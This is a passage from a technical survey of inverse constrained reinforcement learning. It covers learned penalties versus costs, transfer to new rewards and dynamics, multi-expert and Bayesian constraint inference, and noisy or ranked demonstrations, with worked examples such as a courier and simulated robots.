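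Under a hard constraint, any positive cost rules out an action, whatever its reward. Yue and colleagues prove that a cost learned for such a constraint keeps the agent from every action that would earn more than the expert's behaviour in both the old environment and the new one. The proof does not cover actions that would earn more only in the new environment.

They then tested both approaches in four new 7 by 7 grids, where the goal was worth 2, 7, 7 and 15 instead of 1, and 10 percent of moves were random instead of 5 percent. The corrections led to unsafe policies, while the explicit costs led to safe policies that earned about as much as the expert. In a version of the first grid with a soft constraint, the correction was still safe when the goal was worth 1.4 but not when it was worth 1.6. The explicit cost was safe at every value up to 2, the highest they tried.

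The half-cheetah test raised the reward by only 10 percent and added noise to the robot's observations. The correction again failed to keep the robot safe, and the explicit cost did better. The test used three random seeds, and the correction came from Hugessen and colleagues' basic version, not the improved one.

### A bigger penalty, or the same penalty as a cost

Making the penalty much larger can work for a hard limit. If the agent always has a safe alternative, a penalty larger than anything it could gain from a violation has the same effect as a ban. However, training doesn't usually produce a penalty this large, because the penalty stops growing once the learner behaves like the expert.

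Designers could multiply the penalty afterwards, but this would also multiply its errors. If the network wrongly gives safe ground a penalty of 0.01 per step, the error adds up to 10 over 1,000 steps, or to 1,000 if the designers multiply the penalty by 100. A very large penalty is also wrong for a soft limit, because the delivery robot would never take the fast route, even though its budget allows it on a quarter of trips.

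Hugessen and colleagues suggest a better solution, which is to learn the penalty without a multiplier and then use it as the cost in a constrained problem when training an agent for a new task. They point out that this works because the learned penalty is the same as a learned constraint up to a constant factor. In the two-path example, the forbidden state would have a cost of 1.5 and the budget would be zero. The multiplier λ would rise until 10 − 1.5λ was below 8, which happens once λ passes 1.33, and the agent would take the safe path.

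Liu and colleagues doubt that this saves any work, because recovering the original cost from the penalty λc requires knowing λ, and finding λ means solving the original constrained problem. But for many purposes the original cost isn't necessary, because multiplying a cost and its budget by the same number doesn't change which policies are allowed. Designers can set the budget to the expert's own total under the learned penalty. If the expert has the best possible score on reward minus penalty, no policy with the same or a lower total penalty can earn more reward, so the expert is also optimal under this budget. The objection does matter when designers want to enforce a budget in meaningful units, such as 0.05 broken plates per dinner.

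In their transfer experiments, Yue and colleagues reused the correction as a fixed penalty and did not try it as a cost with a new multiplier. Their results are therefore a good reason not to reuse the penalty unchanged, but they don't show that learning it by inverse reinforcement learning was a mistake.

### When the environment changes

An explicit constraint is less reliable when actions have different effects in the new environment. Yue and colleagues give an example with a soft limit. Suppose a path goes through a dangerous cell with a true cost of 1, and the budget is 0.8. The expert avoids the path, but any cost above 0.8 would explain this, and the algorithm happens to learn 0.85. In the new environment, the same path leads through the cell only 90 percent of the time. The learned average cost is 0.85 × 0.9 = 0.765, so the agent takes the path, even though the true average cost of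 0.9 exceeds the budget.

They also derived a limit on how much performance an agent can lose by using a learned cost under new dynamics. The limit holds when the constraint is hard and the same in both environments, and the policy is random enough to visit every safe state with some minimum probability. It is small if the learned cost is accurate, the dynamics are similar, and the cost already works well for the new reward under the old dynamics. But the formula divides by a constant that shrinks exponentially as the planning horizon grows, so the limit is probably too loose to be useful for long tasks.

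Hard constraints also depend on dynamics. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025) shows that these methods approximate the set of states from which failure is unavoidable, rather than the set of failure states. For example, a car travelling at 10 metres per second that can brake at 5 metres per second squared needs 10 metres to stop. Careful drivers never get within 10 metres of a wall at that speed, so an algorithm that learns from them will forbid it. If the road is wet and braking is half as strong, the car needs 20 metres, but the learned constraint still allows it to drive at that speed between 10 and 20 metres from a wall, where it can't avoid a crash.

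The same paper proposes collecting demonstrations under several different dynamics, learning a constraint for each, and keeping only what all the constraints forbid. The resulting constraint should come closer to forbidding only the true failure, which here is hitting the wall. Each new agent would still have to learn how early to brake.

Similarly, a reward learned in one environment transfers only to environments with sufficiently similar dynamics, according to *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Because expert demonstrations are expensive, the paper gives algorithms that select the dynamics under which to collect them, with guarantees on the number of demonstrations needed.

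### Several experts with different goals

Designers may also have demonstrations from experts who were doing different tasks under the same limits. Lindner and colleagues prove that in some cases no single penalty added to each task's reward can account for all the demonstrations, even if the designers know every expert's reward.

The proof uses the same problem with two actions, each of which the agent may use at most half the time. In one task both actions earn 1. In the other, the first action earns 0 and the second earns 1. The only safe policy in either task is to flip a fair coin, so both experts do that. For the coin flip to be optimal, the two actions must have equal value after the penalty. No single penalty can achieve this in both tasks, because the task with equal rewards requires the same penalty on both actions, while the task with unequal rewards requires the penalty on the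 second action to be larger by 1.

Kim and colleagues avoid this problem by learning one cost for all the tasks and giving each task its own multiplier. In the example, the shared cost could be 0 for the first action and 1 for the second, and the multiplier could be 0 in the task with equal rewards and 1 in the other. The two actions then have equal value in both tasks. The multipliers can differ because respecting the same limit can mean giving up more reward in some tasks than in others.

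Rescaling makes the experts' behaviour optimal, but it isn't enough to make a new agent safe. When the rewards are equal and the multiplier is 0, an agent could always choose the first action and break the limit on it. To prevent that, the method would need a second cost for the first action.

The impossibility also requires a soft limit. With a hard limit, one large enough penalty can work for every task. If a violation would gain 1, 5 and 20 in three tasks, a penalty of 21 is enough for all three, but it would fail in a fourth task where a violation gains 50.

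Lindner and colleagues also tested three ways of learning penalties from pooled demonstrations, using 10 by 10 grids with limits on how often the agent could visit certain cells. None of them learned safe policies, even in the original environment, although one had access to the experts' true rewards.

In a simulated road junction, the penalty-based agents usually avoided crashes, which would also have reduced their reward, but they ignored limits that conflicted with the reward, such as the speed limit. They violated constraints much more often when they had to drive straight on after learning from demonstrations of left and right turns. Lindner and colleagues think the penalty was probably no longer the right size. Their method, which builds a set of safe policies from the demonstrations, remained safe in these tests.

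These results look very different from those of Hugessen and colleagues, but Hugessen's team ran different tests. They mostly used boundaries that the robot must never cross, with one task and one reward. Under those conditions, a penalty of the right size is easy to find, and any larger penalty also works. The limits in Lindner and colleagues' grids allowed some visits but not too many, and a fixed penalty is poorly suited to enforcing such limits.

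If the limit is hard, another option is to learn a separate reward for each type of expert and one shared list of forbidden states. The experts can share the list because a forbidden state is off limits whatever their rewards. Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, did this for two simulated experts, one who preferred walking on grass and one who preferred rocks. From 20 unlabelled paths on a 6 by 6 grid, their algorithm found the water that both experts had to avoid, but it also marked some safe cells that neither had visited as forbidden.

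### Choosing between them

How to learn the cost and how to use it are separate decisions. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning is a reasonable way to learn the cost from a single task, because it is easier to tune and did at least as well in tests by Hugessen and colleagues. The cost network's output needs to have no upper limit and should not go negative.

Practitioners should use the result of ordinary inverse reinforcement learning as a fixed penalty only if the limit is hard and the new agent will have the same task, reward and environment as the expert. If the reward might change, or the limit is soft, they should turn the penalty into a cost, with the expert's total cost as the budget and a multiplier retuned for each task. If the limit is soft and the demonstrations come from several tasks, they need a separate multiplier for each task from the start. If the dynamics change, they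 should collect new demonstrations or at least test the agent in a simulator of the new environment, because neither a penalty nor a constraint is sure to remain valid.

For example, a delivery robot that will always work in the same building for the same reward can keep its penalty for entering a forbidden corridor. If the owner might later double the bonus for fast deliveries, the robot should have a constraint instead.

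## Choosing demonstrations that keep the constraint from being too strict

A learned constraint is useful in a new task only if it lets the agent do the task. This is difficult to ensure because demonstrations record what experts did without showing what was forbidden. An expert may have stayed out of a room because it was dangerous or because they had no reason to enter, and the recording would look the same in both cases.

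### Three explanations for one path

Suppose a courier carries parcels from a loading bay to an office. A short cut leads through the kitchen and then the laboratory, but the courier always walks round by the corridor. There is also a terrace, which the courier never visits. Every room has its own door to the corridor, and only the complete short cut saves any time. At least three constraints explain this behaviour, and they disagree about every other errand:

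| Parcel for | Kitchen forbidden | Laboratory forbidden | Everywhere the courier never went forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | Goes by the corridor | Goes by the corridor | Goes by the corridor |
| Kitchen | Can't deliver | Delivers | Can't deliver |
| Laboratory | Delivers | Can't deliver | Can't deliver |
| Terrace | Delivers | Delivers | Can't deliver |

All three constraints produce the recorded path, so another hundred recordings of the same trip wouldn't show which is right. The constraint is not identifiable, meaning that more than one constraint would explain the demonstrations. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that most algorithms look for the smallest constraint that fits. That rules out the last column but leaves open the choice between the kitchen and the laboratory.

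*Learning Constraints from Locally-Optimal Demonstrations under Cost Function Uncertainty* (2020) calls a state certainly unsafe only if every constraint that fits the demonstrations forbids it. None of the three rooms meets this definition.

*Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yue, Li and Liu, 2024) also defines the set of constraints that fit the demonstrations, and it proposes two ways of exploring the environment that make cost estimates accurate with fewer samples. Exploration teaches the agent about the environment, but it cannot show which states the expert was avoiding.

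### Why a flexible learner forbids too much

A neural network tends to end up close to the last column. In the alternating procedure, an entropy bonus makes the learner occasionally wander onto the terrace. This raises the cost there slightly in every round, and no demonstration lowers it.

Kim and colleagues expect an overly strict constraint to work poorly with a new reward, because it forbids any behaviour missing from the demonstrations, even if it is safe.

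One way to keep the constraint from being too strict is to allow only simple shapes, such as a single straight boundary, which can't closely follow the courier's path. But this works only if the designers know the right shape, and no simple shape can describe a building full of walls.

### One constraint for experts with different goals

Suppose a second courier takes parcels from the corridor into the kitchen, which shows that the kitchen is safe. The first courier must have had some reason to avoid the short cut, and it passes through only the kitchen and the laboratory, so the laboratory must be unsafe. Chou and colleagues use the same reasoning on their grids. A third courier who delivered to the terrace would show that the terrace is safe too.

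The multi-task method of Kim and colleagues applies this idea to neural networks. It assumes that the tasks have different, known rewards but the same dynamics and the same safety limits, and it proceeds as follows:

1. Keep only the candidate constraints that every expert satisfied.
2. For each task, train a policy that earns as much reward as possible under the current constraint.
3. Choose the candidate under which the policies' total cost exceeds the experts' by the most, counting all the tasks and all the rounds so far.
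4. Return to step 2.

A new task has no expert whose cost could set the budget, so the budget here is zero for every task. The theory allows negative costs, so a budget of zero can still represent a limit on an average.

Constraints learned separately for each task can still be too strict after they are combined. If ten experts have different destinations and only one uses a certain doorway, the constraints learned from the other nine may all forbid it. If those nine each give the doorway a score of 1 and the tenth gives it 0, the average is 0.9 and the maximum is 1, so the doorway remains forbidden under either method of combining them. When a single constraint is trained on all ten experts' demonstrations, the tenth expert's visits count against any constraint that would forbid the doorway.

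### The ant maze

Kim and colleagues tested this on a simulated ant robot in a maze. The robot started at the top or bottom of the left side and had to reach one of the ten cells in the rightmost column. Each target cell was a separate task. The robot could walk through walls, but every step inside one had a cost of 1. The learner received demonstrations for all ten tasks but no information about where the walls were.

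A network trained on only one task learned walls that weren't there, which would have blocked more than half of the ten tasks. Averaging ten separately learned constraints, or taking their maximum, didn't give a reasonable map either. The network trained on pooled data from all ten tasks roughly recovered the real walls. After only one round, its policies matched the experts' reward and violations across the ten tasks.

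This is good evidence that one task was too few, but weaker evidence that the constraint would work for a new goal, because the same ten tasks served for both learning and evaluation. The robot also didn't have to learn a whole policy from scratch in every round, because a planner chose its route on a 10 by 10 grid and ready-made controllers walked it in each of the four directions. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* has since adopted the multi-task method.

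Pooling demonstrations from different tasks keeps the learned constraint from forbidding safe states. But according to *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, the constraint still forbids both failure states and states from which failure is unavoidable.

### How many experts are enough

To see when demonstrations determine a constraint exactly, describe each policy by how often it takes each action in each state. On a 10 by 10 grid with four actions, this gives a list of 400 frequencies, ρ₁ to ρ₄₀₀. If c₁ to c₄₀₀ are the costs of the same state-action pairs, the average cost per step is

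ρ₁c₁ + ρ₂c₂ + … + ρ₄₀₀c₄₀₀

The policies that exactly use up the budget all lie on a flat surface in a space of 400 dimensions, one for each state-action pair in this grid. Two points fix a line in two dimensions, three fix a plane in three, and 400 fix this surface. Kim and colleagues therefore require as many distinct experts as there are state-action pairs.

That count is slightly too high, though the correct one would still be in the hundreds. The frequencies must add up to one and obey the dynamics, which leaves fewer dimensions to fix. For the same reason, the expert demonstrations can determine the costs only up to changes that affect every policy equally, such as adding the same amount to the cost of every step and raising the budget to match.

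The other conditions are even harder to meet. Each expert must earn the highest reward possible within the limit, and it must be possible to earn more by breaking the limit. The experts must also sometimes take every available action. This is impossible under a hard constraint, because they would have to take the forbidden actions too. It is unlikely even under a soft constraint, because an optimal policy with one limit needs to randomise in at most one state.

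Kim and colleagues call exact identification too strong a goal, because an agent needs correct costs only where it might go in pursuit of reward. Their weaker guarantee assumes that the experts' tasks are a random sample of the tasks the agent will face.

More tasks help rule out constraints that are too strict. Suppose there are 1,000 candidate constraints, and a candidate is bad if it forbids the expert's behaviour in more than 10 percent of tasks. The chance that a bad candidate allows the expert's behaviour in all of K randomly chosen tasks is less than 0.9ᴷ. The chance that any bad candidate does so is therefore below 1,000 × 0.9ᴷ, which drops under 5 percent at K = 94. If designers use 94 tasks and keep only the candidates that allow the expert's behaviour in all of them, they can be 95 percent sure that every candidate they keep allows it in at least 90 percent of tasks overall.

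This deals only with strictness, since a constraint that forbids nothing would also get through. The full theorem covers safety as well. With high probability, at least one of the learned constraints gives policies that satisfy, on average over new tasks,

J(π, c*) − J(π_E, c*) ≤ ε̄T + 3εT

J(π_E, r) − J(π, r) ≤ 2εT

The symbols are the same as in the single-task theorem, plus ε for the error from seeing a limited number of tasks. If both errors are 0.001 and a task lasts 1,000 steps, the agent's cost exceeds the expert's by at most 4 and its reward falls short of the expert's by at most 2.

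However, the number of tasks required grows with 1/ε², so an error this small would require millions of tasks. The theorem is a reason to collect more varied tasks, but not a practical way to calculate how many. Because the theorem covers only the average, the agent could still do badly on an unusual task.

### Treating only mixtures as safe

Lindner and colleagues take the opposite approach and accept a stricter constraint to gain certainty. They treat a policy as safe only if it is a mixture of the experts' behavior. This doesn't require knowing the experts' rewards, and the experts need to have been safe but not good at their tasks.

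They describe each policy by its averages on a set of features. For example, let x be the share of time a robot spends close to people and y the share of time it moves fast. Suppose three safe experts have averages of (0.1, 0.4), (0.4, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.2). A new policy at (0.25, 0.25) is halfway between the first two experts. If the unknown constraint is linear, it limits some weighted sum ax + by to a budget δ, and both experts respected it:

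0.1a + 0.4b ≤ δ

0.4a + 0.1b ≤ δ

Adding these and dividing by two gives 0.25a + 0.25b ≤ δ, so the new policy also satisfies the constraint. This holds for any a, b and δ, so we don't need to know their values.

The same argument works for any mixture. Let expert i have features fᵢ and share wᵢ of the mixture, where the shares are never negative and add up to one. If φ is the list of unknown weights, then φ·fᵢ ≤ δ for every expert, and so

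φ·(w₁f₁ + … + w_k f_k) = w₁(φ·f₁) + … + w_k(φ·f_k) ≤ (w₁ + … + w_k)δ = δ

If there are several linear constraints, this is true of each of them, so the method doesn't need to know how many there are.

The mixtures of the three experts form a triangle, which three limits describe exactly:

x + y ≤ 0.5

2x + y ≥ 0.6

x + 2y ≥ 0.6

The new agent can then learn within these limits by ordinary constrained reinforcement learning. The first limit looks like a sensible safety rule. The other two exist only because no recorded expert was more careful, and they rule out a policy at (0.05, 0.05), even though it spends less time near people and moving fast than any of the experts.

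Lindner and colleagues prove that such caution is unavoidable without further knowledge, because for any policy outside the mixtures, some set of constraints fits all the experts and forbids that policy. For example, a rule that x + y must be at least 0.4 fits all three experts and forbids (0.05, 0.05). This would be an odd rule for two sources of risk, but the algorithm's input doesn't identify them as risks. Designers who are certain that increasing either feature never makes a policy safer could require a and b to be nonnegative. The cost at (0.05, 0.05) then can't be higher than at (0.2, 0.2), so the policy is safe.

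### What the mixtures can and can't do

Lindner and colleagues tested the method on the same kind of grids where the penalty-based agents were unsafe. Over 100 random layouts, it consistently returned safe policies, and their reward approached the best safe reward as the number of demonstrations grew. They compared it with an idealised imitator that stored every expert's exact policy and used the one with the highest reward on the new task. The two methods performed identically when the dynamics stayed the same, but the imitator became unsafe when they changed.

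The identical results support Kim and colleagues' objection that an agent restricted to mixtures can only replay what experts have already done, and so may do very badly at a new task. If the new reward is a weighted sum of the same features, the highest reward in the triangle is always at a corner, and every corner is one of the recorded experts.

The objection is weaker if the reward depends on something other than the safety features, because the agent can then behave in new ways as long as its averages on those features match some mixture of the demonstrations' averages. At a simulated road junction, when the agent had to drive straight on after demonstrations of turns, Lindner and colleagues' method did much better than the idealised imitator.

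The driving policies needed about 200 demonstrations to earn high rewards. With fewer, the safe set was sometimes so small that the search found no policy inside it. The car then used a fallback controller that stopped before the junction, which is safe but earns no reward. Some of the method's good safety record therefore comes from cars that stopped, although every policy the search found within the safe set was safe.

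If the experts are optimal and rewards are weighted sums of the features, the mixtures eventually contain the best safe policy for new tasks like the old ones. The proof relies on every useful corner of the true safe set eventually appearing in the data. If the true set has ten corners, the formula requires about 1,060 expert policies to be 95 percent sure of losing no reward on a new task. The number of corners can grow steeply with the number of features, so a short list of well-chosen features helps a great deal.

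### Asking for a particular demonstration

Most methods use whatever demonstrations they are given. In December 2025, Qiu and colleagues presented an algorithm that chooses where the expert should start and finish. It fits a Gaussian process to the earlier demonstrations and samples several boundaries from it, each consistent with the data. It then finds the point on each boundary where the Gaussian process's uncertainty is highest.

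The next step is to make the expert's path touch the boundary there. An expert who takes the shortest safe path touches an obstacle only if it is in the way, so the algorithm places the start and the goal on opposite sides of the uncertain point. The best positions are to the left and right of the point if the obstacle bulges outwards there, and along the line that crosses the boundary if it curves inwards. Because the direction of the curve is unknown, the algorithm requests demonstrations with both placements.

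Qiu and colleagues compared this with choosing starts and goals at random. The table shows the percentage of sampled positions that each approach misclassified as safe or unsafe.

| Simulated system | Requested demonstrations | Random demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Wheeled vehicle, hardest of three obstacles | 0.44 | 5.08 |
| Quadcopter, hourglass-shaped obstacle | 0.81 | 5.77 |
| Point mass in three dimensions | 0.86 | 2.76 |
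| Point mass in two dimensions, rectangular obstacle | 2.38 | 3.08 |

In the wheeled-vehicle tests, both approaches were accurate well inside the obstacles and differed mainly at the edges. The requested demonstrations also gave better results on a real seven-joint arm, but Qiu and colleagues don't report a percentage because a seven-dimensional space is difficult to sample.

In the simulations, an optimiser served as the expert and always found a path that was at least locally optimal. People are less exact, so their paths would give less precise information about the boundary.

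The requests can also be risky. For most start and goal points, the algorithm required only a 55 percent estimated chance of being safe, and for some only 30 percent. This doesn't matter in a simulation, but a person must be free to refuse. A refusal is useful information, although the algorithm doesn't use it.

### Learning from what would have paid better

When nobody can provide more demonstrations, the method that Zhang and colleagues published in October 2026 can get additional evidence from existing ones. It makes 64 random variations of the expert's actions in each 24-step stretch it examines, and treats as unsafe any that its learned model predicts would have earned more reward than the expert's actions.

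If the expert is optimal and the predictions are exact, this inference must be right. Zhang and colleagues checked it against the true constraints of five simulated robots. Depending on the robot, 92 to 100 percent of the versions the method selected contained at least one real violation.

The stretches need to be fairly long. The half-cheetah must not go too far backwards, and a change in its actions takes time to affect its position. None of its selected versions broke the limit at the first step, but 83 percent did by the last.

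These altered versions are only evidence that something is unsafe, so a constraint learned from them alone is extremely strict. The method balances them with optimality conditions on the expert's own steps, which keep the cost of those steps from rising above zero.

Zhang and colleagues trained constraints with each half of the method alone and with both together. They then measured the share of steps each constraint allowed in a separate dataset that included unsafe behaviour:

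| Robot and limit | Truly safe | Altered versions alone | Optimality conditions alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, speed | 0.774 | 0 | 0.992 | 0.681 |
| Ant, joint movement | 0.632 | 0 | 0.890 | 0.528 |
| Hopper, foot angle | 0.453 | 0 | 0.586 | 0.241 |
| Half-cheetah, position | 0.512 | 0 | 0.394 | 0.360 |
| Walker, speed | 0.259 | 0 | 0.692 | 0.203 |

The altered versions alone led to a constraint that allowed nothing, and the optimality conditions alone usually led to one that was too lenient. Using both produced a constraint much closer to the true one on average, but it was still too strict for all five robots. Under the constraint from altered versions alone, the half-cheetah hardly moved, so it had no violations and a reward of −3. Under the complete method, its reward was 2,338.

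A constraint can allow about the right share of steps but still allow the wrong ones. A further test measured how often a constraint gives an unsafe step a higher cost than a safe one, where guessing would score 50 percent. The complete method scored 99 percent for the half-cheetah, but only 60 percent for the hopper and 62 percent for the ant with limited joint movement.

Even so, policies trained under these constraints had fewer violations than those from an earlier method that learned its constraints from partly unsafe data as well as safe recordings. The reduction ranged from 35 percent for the half-cheetah to 97 percent for the ant with a speed limit, which averaged 2.8 unsafe steps per 1,000 instead of 87.5. The constraints came from safe recordings alone, but training the policies still used the partly unsafe dataset, filtered by the constraint.

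### What to record next

The most useful demonstration to add is usually from an expert with a different goal, especially a goal whose best route passes through a place that the learned constraint forbids but the new agent will need. If the expert goes through, the place is safe. If the expert goes around, that is evidence of danger only if going through would have been clearly better, so the task should give the expert a strong reason to go through.

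Each such task should also test only one suspect place. Either of two rooms could explain the courier's detour, because the short cut went through both. If the short cut had gone through only the laboratory, that room would have been the only possible explanation.

The mix of goals in the demonstrations should resemble the mix that the agent will face. To test for this, designers can hold out the recordings for one or two goals and check the finished constraint against them. If the constraint forbids what the experts did in those recordings, it is too strict, and the designers need recordings with more goals rather than more recordings with the same goals.

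Designers who don't know the experts' rewards and rely on mixtures should look for experts with unusual averages. In the example with three experts, a fourth at (0.25, 0.25) would add nothing to the safe set, but an exceptionally careful one at (0.05, 0.05) would make it four times as large.

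## Working with few, flawed or mixed demonstrations

Designers can't always collect more demonstrations or choose who gives them. A power company's logs cover only the storms that happened, and a camera above a motorway records whoever drives past. Such data may be too limited to determine what is forbidden, and it may show people breaking the limit the designers want to learn.

### Probabilities instead of a single constraint

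When demonstrations are few, many constraints fit them about equally well, but a method that returns only one doesn't show this. Bayesian inference gives every candidate constraint a starting probability, called the prior, and raises or lowers it according to how well the candidate predicts the data. Papadimitriou, Anwar and Brown (2022) applied this to environments with a finite number of states. In their method, as Liu and colleagues describe it, a candidate marks each state as allowed or forbidden and sets a penalty for entering the forbidden ones. The algorithm samples candidates in proportion to their probability given the demonstrations, and the share of samples that forbid a state estimates the probability that it is forbidden.

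In the earlier example with four paths, the best path runs through cell X and the worst through cell W, and the experts use neither. Suppose each cell starts with an even chance of being forbidden. After one trip, that probability rises to 75 percent for X and 50.1 percent for W. After ten trips, it is above 99.99 percent for X but only 51 percent for W. Scobee and Sastry's algorithm would leave W out of the constraint, so a new agent could enter it. The Bayesian result shows that the trips contain almost no evidence about whether W is forbidden.

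Probabilities for single states can be misleading when the constraints on those states are dependent. The courier who avoided the short cut through the kitchen and the laboratory must have been barred from one or both. With an even prior, the three cases are equally likely, so each room has a two-thirds chance of being forbidden. An agent that avoids every room with more than a 60 percent chance of being forbidden would avoid both, although the chance that both are forbidden is only one in three. The terrace stays at 50 percent however often the courier walks the same corridor, because those trips give no information about it.

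Sampling whole lists of forbidden states is impractical when states are continuous. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* therefore presents a variational method, meaning one that fits a simple distribution to approximate the exact answer. For each state and action, a neural network outputs two positive numbers, α and β. These define a Beta distribution over the feasibility φ, which is a distribution over numbers between 0 and 1 with a mean of α/(α + β). The larger the two numbers, the narrower the distribution. Training maximises

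E[log P(demonstrations | φ)] − KL(learned distribution ‖ prior)

where E is the average over the learned distribution and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The first term measures how well the constraint explains the demonstrations. The second is a charge for moving away from the prior.

With a prior that treats all feasibilities as equally likely, the penalty is 0.79 for Beta(8, 2) and 1.8 for Beta(80, 20). Both have a mean of 0.8, but the second is much narrower, and training will produce it only if it improves the fit by more than the difference in penalty. This penalty replaces the sparsity penalty that Anwar and colleagues used, and it also limits how certain the network can become. The agent has to satisfy constraints sampled from the distribution, which makes it more careful where the distribution is wide. On most of the benchmark's tasks, this worked better than learning a single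 constraint.

### Asking for a level of confidence

Subramanian, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, argue that methods which infer a distribution over constraints end up using its mean, which discards information about how much evidence there was. Their method lets the designer choose a confidence level, then looks for a constraint that is at least as strict as the true one with that probability.

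One suggestion is to read φ, the feasibility of a path, as the share of people who would judge the path safe. At a 90 percent confidence level, the method uses the value that φ has a 90 percent probability of exceeding. This value is about 0.63 for Beta(8, 2) and about 0.75 for Beta(80, 20), although both have a mean of 0.8. If designers accept only paths with a feasibility of at least 0.7, both paths would qualify based on the mean, but only the second qualifies at 90 percent confidence.

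| Confidence level | Feasibility used, Beta(8, 2) | Feasibility used, Beta(80, 20) |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| 50% | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| 90% | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| 99% | 0.46 | 0.70 |

The first two rows show that at low confidence levels, less evidence makes the constraint looser, so a designer worried about safety should choose a confidence level well above 50 percent.

The algorithm puts this cautious value in place of φ in the maximum-entropy formula, and otherwise alternates between policy and constraint as usual. To evaluate a path, the network compares it with each demonstration and outputs two numbers between 0 and 1, which act as fractional votes for and against its feasibility. Subramanian and colleagues interpret α − 1 and β − 1 as the vote totals. If so, N demonstrations can produce at most Beta(N + 1, 1), and at confidence level λ the highest feasibility the method can use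 is

(1 − λ)^(1/(N + 1))

At 90 percent confidence, this value is 0.75 with 7 demonstrations and 0.98 with 100. A small dataset therefore makes the constraint strict, even for paths that closely resemble the experts' paths.

### Knowing when to stop collecting

Designers can use the same idea to decide when to stop collecting demonstrations. They choose a confidence level and the reward they need, infer a constraint, and train a policy under it. If the policy earns too little reward, they collect more demonstrations, infer a looser constraint at the same confidence level, and train again. They repeat this until the policy earns enough. This is practical because they can measure the reward without knowing the true constraint.

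Subramanian and colleagues tested this on a simulated walking robot at 80 percent confidence, with 100, 200 and 300 demonstrations. The share of runs with a violation fell below 20 percent in all three cases, and rewards rose with the number of demonstrations. As they raised the required reward in steps from 1,000 to 2,000, they needed more demonstrations. With 150 demonstrations, raising the confidence level from 30 to 90 percent reduced both violations and reward. Levels of 70 to 80 percent gave the best balance between the two in their tests.

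They treat a violation rate below 20 percent as agreeing with the 80 percent confidence level, but the two numbers measure different things. Confidence is the probability that the whole constraint is strict enough, while the violation rate is the share of runs in which the agent broke the true limit. A slightly loose constraint might lead to a violation in every run or in hardly any. At 70 percent confidence, violation rates fell below 30 percent for four of five simulated robots. All the methods did badly on the fifth, a pendulum that earned extra reward on the forbidden side.

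The stopping rule has two other weaknesses. If the true limit makes the required reward unreachable, no amount of data will satisfy the rule, and the designers will eventually have to decide that the target is too high. Also, every recording adds votes, so a hundred nearly identical trips can increase the method's confidence even though they add almost no variety.

### Generated trajectories

Xu and Liu (2024) try to reduce the uncertainty by adding artificial data. Their method, which Liu and colleagues also describe, first separates two reasons for an unclear prediction. It runs the constraint network several times with a different random part switched off each time. If half the runs give a path a feasibility of 0.05 and half give it 0.95, the correct label would improve the network a lot. If every run gives 0.5, the network consistently rates the path as borderline, and another label would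 change little.

The measure of disagreement is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the separate predictions. For yes-or-no predictions, this gives 0.69 − 0.20 = 0.49 in the first case and 0.69 − 0.69 = 0 in the second. Xu and Liu add a penalty for this disagreement to the training objective.

A second model recombines recorded states and actions into new paths, guided by the task reward. Paths labelled feasible join the expert's data, and those labelled infeasible join the learner's, so the constraint network trains on a much more varied set.

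This can stop a network from behaving erratically between recorded paths, but the generated paths contain no new observations of an expert. If a generated path crosses the courier's terrace, its label can only come from the model's existing assumptions about the terrace. The versions of the network may then all give the same wrong answer. Real recordings from a courier who delivers there would be far more valuable.

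### Experts who make mistakes

An expert may make mistakes in performing the task, in staying within the safety limit, or in both. When Kim and colleagues added noise to their experts' actions, the new agents still earned more reward than the experts and were just as safe.

Matching the expert's safety is a weaker guarantee when the expert is careless, because the method sets the budget to the expert's own cost. If noise pushes the expert over a safety limit on 2 percent of steps, the constraint has to allow that, and the new agent may cross the limit just as often. Designers who want an agent to be safer than the people it learns from need a way to tell good runs from bad ones.

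*Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reports a harsher test, in which random actions during data collection caused violations in 20, 50 or 80 percent of a half-cheetah expert's runs. As this share rose, the new agents broke the limit more often and earned less reward. The performance of a plain classifier and an adapted imitation method declined most. The maximum-entropy method declined least, but it too got much worse at 80 percent. Hugessen and colleagues later kept violations near zero at all three levels on the same robot, with and without a multiplier, so the implementation, as well as the data, may have contributed to the earlier failures.

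If the constraint is an absolute ban, the model gives any trip through a forbidden cell probability zero, so a single mistake by the expert rules out the correct constraint. A finite penalty makes such trips less likely but still possible. In the example with four paths, suppose the expert takes the forbidden first path on 1 trip in 10. With no penalty, the model predicts that the expert will take it 66 percent of the time. A penalty of 2.9 on cell X lowers the prediction to 10 percent, which matches the demonstrations.

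But this penalty depends on how careless the expert was. If the expert had slipped on 1 trip in 100 instead, the penalty would be 5.3, although the danger in cell X would be the same. The demonstrations alone don't show whether a rule is mild and carefully followed or serious and sometimes broken.

### Ranking the demonstrations

A person who watches the recordings can often tell these apart. In *Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models*, Papadimitriou and Brown (2024) ask the person to sort runs into a few groups, such as good, bad and very bad. Every run in a better group then counts as preferred to every run in a worse one. Sorting 180 runs into three groups of 60 gives 10,800 comparisons without anyone making them one by one.

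Let Rᵢ be the average reward per step of run i, including the unknown penalties, and let k be the strength of the preference. The model gives the probability that a person prefers run i to run j as

P(i preferred to j) = exp(kRᵢ − m) / (exp(kRᵢ − m) + exp(kRⱼ))

Without the margin m, this is the standard Bradley–Terry model of choices. It represents which run is better but not by how much, so hitting a branch and hitting a pedestrian can end up with similar penalties. A margin fixes this by requiring a larger gap between the two runs. If kRᵢ exceeds kRⱼ by 2, the probability that the person chooses run i is 88 percent without a margin but 50 percent with a margin of 2. To explain the choice equally well, the algorithm has to increase the penalty on the worse run.

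The algorithm searches by switching a possible constraint on or off, or by slightly changing one penalty. It always keeps a change that makes the rankings more likely, and sometimes keeps one that makes them less likely, to explore alternatives. The search only rescores recorded runs, so it doesn't require training a policy.

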